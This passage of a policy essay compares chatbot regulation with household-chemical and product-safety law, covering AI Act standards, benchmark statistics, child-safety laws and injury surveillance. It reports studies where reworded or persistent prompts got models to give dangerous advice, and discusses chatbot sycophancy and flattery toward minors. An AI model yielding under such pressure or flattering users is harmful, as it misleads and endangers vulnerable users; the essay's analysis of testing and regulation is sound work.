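The two high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, and were delayed partly because standards were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and points companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give them the legal presumption that an air fryer's maker gets from following a standard.

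### Crash tests and benchmarks

Better standards would not help much if laboratories had no reliable way to test a chatbot. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators wrongly treat benchmarks like crash tests. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has a quarter as much at 50 kilometres an hour as at 100. If the car protects its passengers in the faster crash, engineers have good reason to expect that it will in the slower one. They can therefore use one test to predict the results of many crashes that they never stage. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a question determine a model's answer.

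Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 requests from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They put each one in 20 forms that kept the meaning but changed details such as capitalization and the wording of the introduction. They gave every form to 11 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between forms, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. Qwen2-7B refused to help with drug smuggling when the request was in one form and gave advice when it was in another.

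These were fairly small models, an automated judge makes mistakes, and a 5% difference is only eight requests out of 160. But the capital letters should have made no difference, and a company that could choose how the questions were written could choose the form that gave it the best score.

Car crash tests can miss serious dangers. In the 1990s, American airbags powerful enough to protect an unbelted adult in a fast crash killed children and small adults in slow ones. The US road safety agency attributes more than 290 deaths to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Engineers worked out that the bags were striking people who sat too close to them, and regulators added tests with smaller dummies. It is much harder to know which test to add when an AI model answers a dangerous request because of a change in punctuation.

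Statisticians can put a limit on a failure rate without knowing what causes the failures, as long as the test conversations resemble real ones. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is "no reliable way to quantify or bound" the risk. The difficulty is that such testing requires a very large number of conversations.

### Three million clean conversations

Suppose a chatbot does serious harm in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a laboratory runs *n* independent test conversations. The probability that none of them goes wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* for which the probability of a clean result would be below 5%. The highest value that remains is the solution of

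(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*

If a laboratory tests n conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, 300 conversations with no failures are enough to show, at that confidence level, that the rate is below one in a hundred. To show that it is below one in a million, the rate used in the earlier example of 624,000 serious harms a year, the laboratory would need about three million conversations with no failures.

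After a single failure, the laboratory would need about 4.7 million conversations to support the same claim. Good products would often fail the test, since a chatbot that did harm only once in ten million conversations would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million.

A medicine's licence does not meet this standard either. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the trials rule out only rates above one in a thousand. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the next year after researchers linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs on more than 30,000 infants, about the number the rule of three requires to rule out a risk of that size. Ruling out a risk of one in a million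 would require trials a hundred times larger, which would not be feasible.

A company can test a chatbot by having another model play the user and generate millions of conversations, but it still has to identify the harmful ones. Reading three million conversations at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. An automated judge is much faster, but if it misses half of the harmful conversations, the company needs six million conversations instead of three million to catch the same number.

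The conversations also have to be independent and realistic. Rewriting 160 requests in 20 ways produces 3,200 prompts but far fewer independent trials, because a model that handles one version of a request well will probably handle most of the others well. Realism is even harder to achieve because, before release, a company can only guess what people will ask, though records from an earlier model help. Campaigners' tests cannot supply a realistic rate because, like the toy tests, they are designed to find failures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards.

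A laboratory needs far fewer test conversations if it knows which kind to test. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is about a child's dose of medicine, and that one in a million of all conversations gives a wrong dose. Among the conversations about doses, the rate is then one in a thousand, and 3,000 test conversations without a wrong dose are enough to rule out a rate that high. A regulator could reasonably ask for that test before release. The method works only for harms that somebody has thought of, but product standards have always had this limitation, as the airbags showed.

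### Safety over a long conversation

Most safety benchmarks score a model's answer to a single question, while some people talk to chatbots for hours. The filters on the teddy bear Kumma worked at first but failed in longer sessions. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this kind of decline in three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. In each conversation, one copy of a model was the assistant and another copy played a user who kept pressing for either medical guidance that should come from a professional or dangerous information about building weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

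In the short version of the experiment, each side produced two alternative messages at each of 11 steps, so one opening request branched into 2,048 conversations. Salmani and Lewis repeated this ten times for each model and request. In the long version, the branches would soon have been too many to follow, so they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations of 101 messages each for every model and request.

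All three models always gave a safe first reply to the weapons request. By the eleventh message, 52% to 61% of their replies were safe, and by the last message, 36% to 44% were. On the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–46% by the eleventh message and 15–28% by the last. A benchmark that scored only the first reply would have given every model a perfect score on the weapons request.

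The simulated user's messages tended to become milder as the assistant's replies got worse, which suggests that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely. Salmani and Lewis caution, however, that a mild message can still be an indirect request for the same thing.

The percentages should not alarm parents who ask a chatbot one question about a fever. Few people demand the same forbidden information fifty times, and the experiment covered only two requests. Its medical results are particularly hard to interpret because the classifier might label a correct dose as unsafe simply for being specialised advice. Consumer products may also have filters around the model. Still, if a testing standard does not specify how long the conversations should be, a company can pass by testing only the lengths at which its product performs best.

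### Standards for features, misuse and process

An air fryer's safety standard requires that the handle stay cool and that the machine not catch fire when misused, but it doesn't certify every meal. A standard for chatbots could likewise cover particular features without predicting every answer. This is probably the best reply to the argument that AI is untestable.

Parental alerts are a good candidate for a testing standard, because a tester can see whether they arrive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising more safeguards, including parental controls. When Common Sense Media tested it, the alert system triggered only twice across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Harm also found that alerts almost never arrived when a simulated child seemed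 to be in crisis. OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's findings, saying the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work. A standard could prevent some of these disputes by specifying in advance how to link the accounts, which messages should trigger an alert and how quickly the parent should receive it.

Rules about specific features can miss the harm they are meant to prevent. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong a conversation, but kept other phrases that invited users to stay. It would have complied with a ban on follow-up questions. *China's War on 'Lying Flat' Comes for Companion Chatbots* (Dellinger, 2026) describes broader Chinese rules, in force since July, that ban companion chatbots for minors and forbid chatbots from "excessively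 catering to users" or inducing emotional dependence. Such broad wording is harder to evade than a list of banned phrases, but it is also much harder for a laboratory to test, and a company could not be sure in advance whether it had complied.

The European Union's new ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent shows how a law can deal with misuse of a general-purpose system. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, as well as any other system if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. According to the amending regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce"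 its likelihood, so the provider does not have to prove that no user will ever succeed.

Legislators could extend this approach to chatbots that give wrong doses or encourage self-harm, but it would be harder to apply. A filter can recognize a naked body more easily than bad medical advice, which may differ from good advice by only one number. Overly cautious safeguards would also do more harm here than they do for images, since people lose nothing of value when a chatbot refuses to undress a stranger in a photo.

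Process standards are the easiest to write, which may be why the first standard under the AI Act was one. An auditor can check that a company keeps records, assigns responsibility for safety and investigates complaints, regardless of what the model says. These standards suit a product that changes often, because the company can follow the same procedure for each update. But a company can follow every procedure and still release a bad chatbot, so process standards make more sense alongside tests of specific hazards than in place of them.

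Stanovsky and colleagues would stop using benchmarks as a basis for approval. They would require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk applications, and rely on warnings and disclaimers for lower-risk ones. This approach is sensible for a hospital, where a doctor can check the answer, but a parent using a chatbot at home late at night has no expert to consult. The approach also requires regulators to sort systems by application, and a general-purpose chatbot has both high-risk and lower-risk uses.

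Any numerical test also needs a pass mark. In *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) named ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of any definition of acceptable harm. Ministers would have to define acceptable harm before they could say how much evidence was enough. If they would tolerate one serious failure in a thousand conversations about children's medicines, a company would need 3,000 conversations without a serious failure. A limit of one in a million would raise that to three million.

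## Household-chemical rules and their AI counterparts

Drain cleaner has to be caustic to work, so testing it before sale can't make it safe to drink. Laws on household chemicals therefore focus on managing the danger. Labels warn the adult who buys the bottle, child-resistant caps slow down the toddler who finds it, and ingredient limits keep some substances out of shops altogether. Since 2025, American states have passed chatbot laws with a rough counterpart to each of these measures. The chemical rules have a decades-long record, including some failures, while the chatbot laws are too new to have much of one.

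### Warning labels

The US Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 covers a household substance if it has a listed hazard, such as being toxic, corrosive or flammable, and could cause substantial injury or illness in ordinary or foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes a child swallowing the substance, according to guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, so a bleach company can't avoid the Act by arguing that bleach isn't meant to be drunk.

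The label must carry a signal word, which is "DANGER" for substances that are extremely flammable, corrosive or highly toxic, and "WARNING" or "CAUTION" for the rest. Highly toxic substances also need the word "POISON". The label must name the main hazard and the chemical responsible for it, explain how to handle the product and give first-aid instructions where needed. Companies may not undercut these warnings with a reassuring claim, such as that the product is safe around pets.

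The signal word depends on measured toxicity. A substance is highly toxic if a single swallowed dose of 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills at least half of a group of ten or more rats within 14 days. The Act does not require companies to test on animals, and they can use other evidence. The European Union's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging works similarly but has different thresholds. A substance that people might swallow gets "Danger" if its lethal dose is at most 300 milligrams per kilogram, and "Warning" if it is above 300 and up to 2,000. European labels also carry pictograms in red-bordered diamonds, which help people who cannot read the language on the bottle.

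The evidence that labels prevent poisoning is fairly weak. A toddler cannot read "DANGER", and pictures may not help either. In 1982, David Fergusson and colleagues in New Zealand reported a trial of "Mr Yuk" stickers, which show a grimacing green face. Families who received the stickers had no significant reduction in child poisonings. Labels probably do more for adults, and the first-aid text is useful if someone is poisoned despite the warnings. If no label would be adequate, the CPSC can ban the product. The Act already bans most children's products that contain a hazardous substance, with exceptions for products such as chemistry sets.

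### Child-resistant packaging

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 lets US regulators require child-resistant packaging, which does not depend on anyone reading a label. The requirement applies to listed products, often above a threshold, such as liquids with at least 10% turpentine or packages with more than one gram of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). The packaging must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open, but it need not keep out all of them. The CPSC cannot prescribe a particular design, so companies can use any that passes the test.

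eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, the US government's online text of the rules, describes the test in great detail. The tester sits two children aged 42 to 51 months in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, hands them identical packages and asks them to try to open them. After five minutes the tester demonstrates how, and the children get another five minutes. Testers may not offer a reward or call it a game. They start with 50 children and add further groups of 50, up to 200, if the result is close.

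At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. A cap can therefore count as child-resistant even if 40 children in a full panel of 200 open it. For most packages, at least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must also open one within five minutes, and then open and properly close another within one minute. CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* explains that the agency does not approve packages before sale. The company that fills the bottle certifies the packaging itself, much as an air fryer's maker certifies its own product in Europe.

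In 1972, 216 American children under five died of accidental poisoning. The yearly average for 2016 to 2018 was about 24, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*. Child-resistant packaging cannot explain the whole decline, because medical care improved and poison advice lines spread over the same decades. In a 1996 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, CPSC economist Gregory Rodgers estimated the packaging's effect on child deaths from oral prescription drugs. After adjusting for the long-term decline in accidents and for how much medicine people were taking, Rodgers estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate by up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992.

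The economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found that safety caps, required on aspirin since 1972, had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning, and that poisonings from painkillers in general were rising. Viscusi thought parents had become less careful. Some left the stiff caps off, while others put "child-proof" bottles within children's reach and grew just as relaxed about unprotected medicines. If he was right, a safety rule can lead to injuries by making people feel safe enough to take less care.

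There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of this claim. Acetaminophen was replacing aspirin in many homes during the 1970s and was not required to have a safety cap until 1980, so some of the extra poisonings may reflect the larger number of acetaminophen bottles in homes. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi conceded that the effect of the caps could not be separated precisely from other changes in behaviour. Deaths also matter more than incidents. A cap that slows a child down might reduce how much children swallow without reducing how many of them swallow something. In 2002, Rodgers estimated that safety caps had cut child deaths from aspirin, the drug in Viscusi's example, by about a third.

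Still, the complaint about caps left off bottles was plausible enough to change the rules. Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages* reports that adults had complained since 1970 that they could not open the packages. The adult test panels had been made up of people aged 18 to 45, who have the least trouble with stiff caps. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with people aged 50 to 70. For most products, companies can also sell one size in an ordinary package marked "This Package for Households Without Young Children".

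### Laundry packets and a voluntary standard

Liquid laundry packets are small, bright and soft, and toddlers bite them. Injury reports began to appear in the regulator's data in 2012, according to CPSC's *Liquid Laundry Packets Post Implementation Period Report Through 2018*. The agency's staff asked the industry to act in 2013, and in October 2015 the standards body ASTM published a voluntary standard that covered packaging, labels, taste and how quickly the film dissolves. The European Union made similar measures compulsory the same year. Its rules require the film to hold together for 30 seconds in water and to taste bad enough to repel a child within six seconds.

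Two groups of researchers then used calls to American poison centres to measure the effect of the voluntary standard. Rodgers (2021), in *Evaluation of the impact of the voluntary safety standard*, used monthly data on children under six from July 2012 to December 2017 and found that the standard was associated with a 28.6% fall in the rate of reported exposures and a 36.8% fall in those that needed medical treatment. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Only a Modest Decrease in Exposure* (2019) put the fall in exposures for the same age group at only 18%, and reported an increase among older children and adults.

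The two results are compatible. Rodgers adjusted for sales, seasons and existing trends, so the 28.6% is measured against what would probably have happened without the standard, while the 18% is the unadjusted fall over time. Both teams had a stake in the standard. Rodgers worked for the agency that had asked for it, and the hospital's researchers wanted a stricter one that made companies wrap each packet separately. They also objected that the standard gave companies six ways to make a container child-resistant, when the government could have held them all to the 1970 Act's test.

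The standard may also have reduced some injuries less than others. *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets* found that in Canada, poisonings peaked in 2015 as a share of hospital-reported injuries, but eye injuries increased between 2012 and 2022. A bitter film discourages a child from swallowing the packet, but it doesn't protect the child's eyes if the packet bursts when squeezed.

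### Limits on ingredients

An ingredient limit doesn't require parents to do anything. In 1978, the United States banned household paint containing more than 0.06% lead, and since 2009 the limit has been 0.009%, or 90 parts per million. The average lead level in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, although removing lead from petrol probably explains most of that drop. The ban didn't address lead paint already on walls, which remains in tens of millions of American homes.

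The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year and to supply safety data on it. An annex then restricts particular substances in particular uses. Several phthalates, for example, may make up no more than 0.1% of the soft plastic in a toy. At the end of 2011, the same annex stopped most consumer sales of paint strippers based on dichloromethane, a solvent whose vapour can kill in a closed bathroom. American shops kept selling them with warning labels until 2019, and the labels failed to prevent several deaths among users in that time.

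Companies can respond to a limit by switching to something similar. After parents and regulators turned against bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and till receipts, some manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S, which seems to have similar hormonal effects. Toxicologists call this regrettable substitution. The invitations to stay in the conversation that remained in ChatGPT for Teens may be a mild example.

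### Disclosure and break reminders

The chatbot laws can be matched with the chemical rules roughly as follows.

| Household chemicals | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Signal word and hazard statement | Notice that the user is talking to AI; break reminders |
| First-aid text | Referral to a crisis line |
| Child-resistant cap | Age checks and parental controls |
| Limit on an ingredient | Limit on a design feature, such as simulated affection |

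California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, mostly requires the chatbot equivalents of warning labels and first-aid instructions. A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if they could reasonably mistake it for a person, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The company must always tell users it knows are minors. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies must warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors. They must also publish a protocol for handling suicidal conversations and report each year how many users they referred to crisis services.

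The bill was stricter in July 2025, when California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* described it. That draft would have required companies to remind all users, including adults, and to take reasonable steps to avoid giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. The legislature kept the label but dropped the limit on rewards, probably the more useful of the two.

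If reminders appear only every three hours, a teenager can talk to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening, more than 17 hours a week, without seeing one. More frequent reminders might not achieve much either. TikTok offered teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use, and NPR reported in 2024 that, according to the company's internal documents, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could dismiss that prompt with a passcode, and a video feed is not a companion, so the result doesn't apply directly to chatbots. But it is a reason to expect little from a notice that users can click away.

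Most people already know that a chatbot is not human, which is a more basic problem with telling them so. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on the companion service Character.AI. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that year that the boy knew the character was not real, and that a message above every chat said everything the characters said was made up. The case suggests that people can be attached to a chatbot even when it is correctly labeled. One case cannot show that disclosure never helps, however, and some younger children may be confused about what they are talking to.

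First-aid instructions are always on a bleach bottle, but a chatbot has to detect an emergency before it can offer a helpline. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A company could instead display a helpline number on the screen at all times. The number would then be visible in every emergency, although users might soon stop noticing it.

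### Age checks and parental controls

A child-resistant cap uses grip strength to screen out children, and most people can open it without proving who they are. A chatbot has no such physical test, so the company has to ask users for evidence of their age or guess it.

New York's law, S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, requires age checks. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that its protections extend to any user whose age the company has not checked. The restricted version is therefore the default, like the safety cap, and adults have to prove their age to get the ordinary one. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer several ways to prove age, including one that needs no government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

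These checks could be judged the way the packaging test judges bottle caps, with a pass mark for adults as well as children. Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its age check is right 95% of the time for both groups. That would comfortably exceed the pass marks for a bottle cap, but the check would still treat 500,000 minors as adults and 4.5 million adults as minors. Nearly a third of the people on the restricted version would be adults. Legislators could reasonably set both marks, because a law that measured only how many children got through would push companies to use checks that misclassify many adults, much like a cap that older people cannot open.

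Children can also switch to a less restrictive online service, whereas a toddler who cannot open a bottle of bleach does not look for a brand that is easier to open. In 2025, David Lang and colleagues reported that in American states that required age checks for pornography, internet searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant one rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The researchers could not tell teenagers' searches from adults', but the pattern is discouraging. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

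Privacy is a serious objection to age checks, and New York's deletion rule only partly answers it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which a contractor had handled in age-related appeals. Prompt deletion reduces the damage from such a leak, but it won't reassure people who would rather not link an identity card to conversations about an illness or a marriage, and they may stop asking.

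Outright bans, like China's on companion chatbots for minors, go further than checks. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s from November 2025 but still let them make stories and videos. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that the GUARD Act, the US bill to ban AI companions for minors, is worded so broadly that it could cut minors off from almost any chatbot. The group objects that broad age limits would restrict the free expression of children and adults. It accepts age limits for erotic chatbots, where the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* gives legislators more room to impose them.

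On this point the comparison with chemicals supports the critics. A three-year-old loses nothing when a safety cap keeps the bleach closed, but a 16-year-old who is shut out of a chatbot may lose a tutor or a place to ask an embarrassing question. Partly for this reason, California's governor in 2025 vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not have harmful conversations with them. That standard could have amounted to a ban.

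In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, which relies more on supervision. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A June analysis for the California Legislature, written before the final amendments, described controls that would let parents set time limits or switch off access for children under 16.

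Parental controls work only if parents use them. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Safety caps reach far more families because they come with the bottle. Automatic alerts have a different weakness, because teenagers who know that a chatbot will alert their parents might stop confiding in it or switch to one that won't. An alert is probably still worth having when a child is in immediate danger, but a regulator should check how often alerts arrive and what teenagers do afterwards.

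Viscusi's worry applies here too. A parent who sees "for Teens" may treat the product like a bottle with a safety cap and supervise it less, even though ChatGPT for Teens did badly in Common Sense Media's tests. Researchers could study this effect fairly easily by surveying families before and after they switch to a teen version. Hazardous-substance law has a sensible rule about false reassurance, and legislators could copy it by barring companies from advertising a chatbot as safe for children unless it has passed a stated test.

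### Limits on affection and flattery

New York's law also restricts what goes into the product, banning twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the ban extends to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

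Training a chatbot not to profess love addresses the source of the problem more directly than a reminder every three hours, because it changes the product for every child who uses it, including those whose parents have never opened the settings.

The limit is hard to set. "Good question", for example, might be flattery, ordinary politeness or an accurate assessment. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) objected on behalf of the computer industry that such vagueness would discourage useful AI for young people, and wanted the rules to protect only children under 13.

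Some of the categories are much easier to test than others. A laboratory could ask a chatbot a thousand times, in different wordings, whether it is human or loves the user, and count the wrong answers. Most judges would agree on the count. To test for flattery, a laboratory could present the same bad essay as the user's own and as a stranger's, and compare the marks the chatbot gives, but the regulator would still have to decide how large a difference to allow. New York's attorney general would help both companies and children by starting with chatbots' claims to be human or to love the user.

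The law's scope is another problem. It covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the company markets it as a companion. Bot Mutiny notes that tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a homework tutor that also chats about football seems to be covered. The Business Council of New York State made a similar complaint about an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, saying it would cover language-learning apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of companions. This seems to understate the risk from assistants. A teenager can grow attached to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sold as a friend, and companies could very easily avoid a rule that covered only products labelled "companion".

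It is also uncertain how much removing the affection would help. In a four-week experiment that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported in 2025, 981 adults used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more engaging voice. Heavier daily use went with more loneliness and emotional dependence across all the versions. The participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use, and findings from adults may not apply to lonely 14-year-olds with a favourite character. Still, the result gives some support to time limits, and legislators should be cautious about assuming that a colder voice would solve the problem.

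California's SB 1119 is less specific. Levy reports that companies must assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. This is closer to REACH, which makes companies produce the safety data, than to a list of banned ingredients. The law doesn't have to define flattery, but the quality of the protection depends a lot on the auditors. California and New York are trying different methods at almost the same time, so researchers can compare them if both states collect the data.

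### Toxicity without a fixed dose

A manufacturer can print a signal word such as "Danger" on a chemical's label in advance because every bottle in a batch contains the same liquid, and a given dose per kilogram affects most people in roughly the same way. A model's hazard depends much more on who is using it and what they have already said. The reply "You're right, they don't understand you" is harmless to someone grumbling about a colleague but could be dangerous to someone with paranoid delusions.

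Time spent talking is the closest thing a chatbot has to a dose. Salmani and Lewis found that safety declined as conversations went on, so limiting their length makes some sense for harms of that kind. But a limit would not stop a chatbot from recommending the wrong amount of fever medicine in one message. A single label or time limit for the whole product would have to treat these as the same hazard, although a chatbot's hazards, unlike those of a bottle of bleach, vary from one customer to the next.

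The product can also change after it is labeled. CPSC staff recommend that companies retest a safety cap when they change its material or the substance inside, or when they receive complaints. A chatbot company that followed the same advice would have to retest after every significant update to the model. Rerunning an automated test of whether the chatbot claims to be human takes little effort, but a study of whether teenagers become dependent on it takes months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

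Chemical law has one category that resembles the chatbot problem more closely. A strong sensitizer is a substance that causes an allergic or similar reaction in some people, but only after repeated contact. The harm depends on the person and their past exposure, so a test on ten rats is not much use. The CPSC has never codified a test for strong sensitizers. It reviews the evidence on particular substances and keeps a list of those it has found to qualify. A regulator could build a list of chatbot features in the same way, adding unpredictable rewards or professions of love once there was good evidence that they harmed some users. It would not first have to determine how toxic a conversation is.

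## Detecting harms that are rare in any one use

A regulator needs evidence of harm before it can list a chatbot feature as a hazard. When a harm is spread across many users, that evidence is scattered, because each family or doctor sees one or two cases at most. Product regulators have spent half a century building systems to collect such cases. AI has only rough equivalents, and some of its harms would be hard to detect even with better systems.

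### Hospital records, poison centres and complaints

The CPSC relies mainly on hospitals. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects records from a sample of emergency departments, and CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes the procedure. When an injured patient arrives, staff ask what happened and write the answer in the medical record. At the end of the day, a coordinator reads the department's records for injuries that involved consumer products and gives each product a code. Walk-behind and riding lawn mowers, for example, have different codes. The coordinator adds details such as the patient's age and diagnosis and sends the case to the CPSC, whose analysts begin looking for new hazards the same day. Investigators later interview some of the patients or their relatives.

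To estimate national totals, CPSC statisticians group emergency departments by size and location and sample hospitals from each group. If a hospital represents 50 similar ones, each of its cases counts 50 times. NEISS supplies almost 400,000 cases a year, according to CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress*. The agency used these cases to estimate, for example, that emergency departments treated 180,224 toy-related injuries in the year to September 2023.

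An injury "associated with" a product was not necessarily caused by it. The largest category, with about 3.9 million injuries, is home structures and construction materials, which includes stairs and floors. Most of these people presumably tripped on stairs that had nothing wrong with them. The CPSC uses the totals to decide which products to investigate, and the interviews to help work out whether the product was at fault.

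A sample like this measures common injuries well but is poor at detecting rare ones. In July 2026, CPSC (2026) announced that it would replace NEISS by early 2027, because only about 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments took part and 14 states had no participating hospital. Suppose a new gadget injures 100 people in a year and they are equally likely to go to any hospital. The 70 hospitals would see 1.4 of these people on average, with about a one in four chance of seeing none. The new system, NEISS-R, will draw electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports an increase from roughly 400,000 to 2 million records a year.

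Poison centres can notice a new hazard sooner because worried parents call them directly. The 53 American centres handled 2,092,689 human exposures to possible poisons in 2024 (America's Poison Centers, 2026). They upload their data about every five minutes and call people back to learn how cases turned out (America's Poison Centers, *National Poison Data System*).

Poison centres can detect a rare harm quickly, as they did with laundry detergent packets. In early May 2012, centres in Charlotte and Philadelphia learned of three toddlers who had bitten into packets and become so ill that they needed breathing tubes. On 17 May the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the poison centres' association began tracking exposures to the packets under a separate code. Within a month the centres had recorded 485 exposures, nearly all in children aged five or under. CDC's *Health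 Hazards Associated with Laundry Detergent Pods* reports that 80% of those young children had symptoms, compared with 63% of children exposed to other laundry detergents. The CDC could not calculate a harm rate, though, because it did not know how many homes with small children used the packets. It also suspected that parents were more likely to call about an unfamiliar product.

Three cases were enough to start an investigation because the cause was obvious when a child bit a packet and soon began to vomit. Harm from a chatbot's advice is rarely that easy to trace. If a parent follows a chatbot's advice and gives a child too much fever medicine, the poison centre will record the medicine but will learn about the chatbot only if somebody asks. Poison centres could add a code for AI advice about as quickly as they added one for the packets, and this would probably be the cheapest improvement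 available.

Doing the same for self-harm would be harder. NEISS hospitals record suicide attempts, but they do so for a wider CDC programme, and the CPSC does not release those cases. An emergency doctor would also have to find out about conversations that may have gone on for months.

Consumers can report a product themselves through the CPSC's hotline or its website, SaferProducts.gov. Complaints can reveal near misses that never reach a hospital. But they come only from people who blame the product, and a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy may think the chatbot is working properly.

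### The duty to report defects

Companies often hear about a problem before anyone else, so the law makes them pass the news on. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies to manufacturers, distributors and retailers. They must "immediately inform" the CPSC when they have information that reasonably supports any of four conclusions:

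- the product breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied
- it breaks another rule or ban that the CPSC enforces
- it has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public
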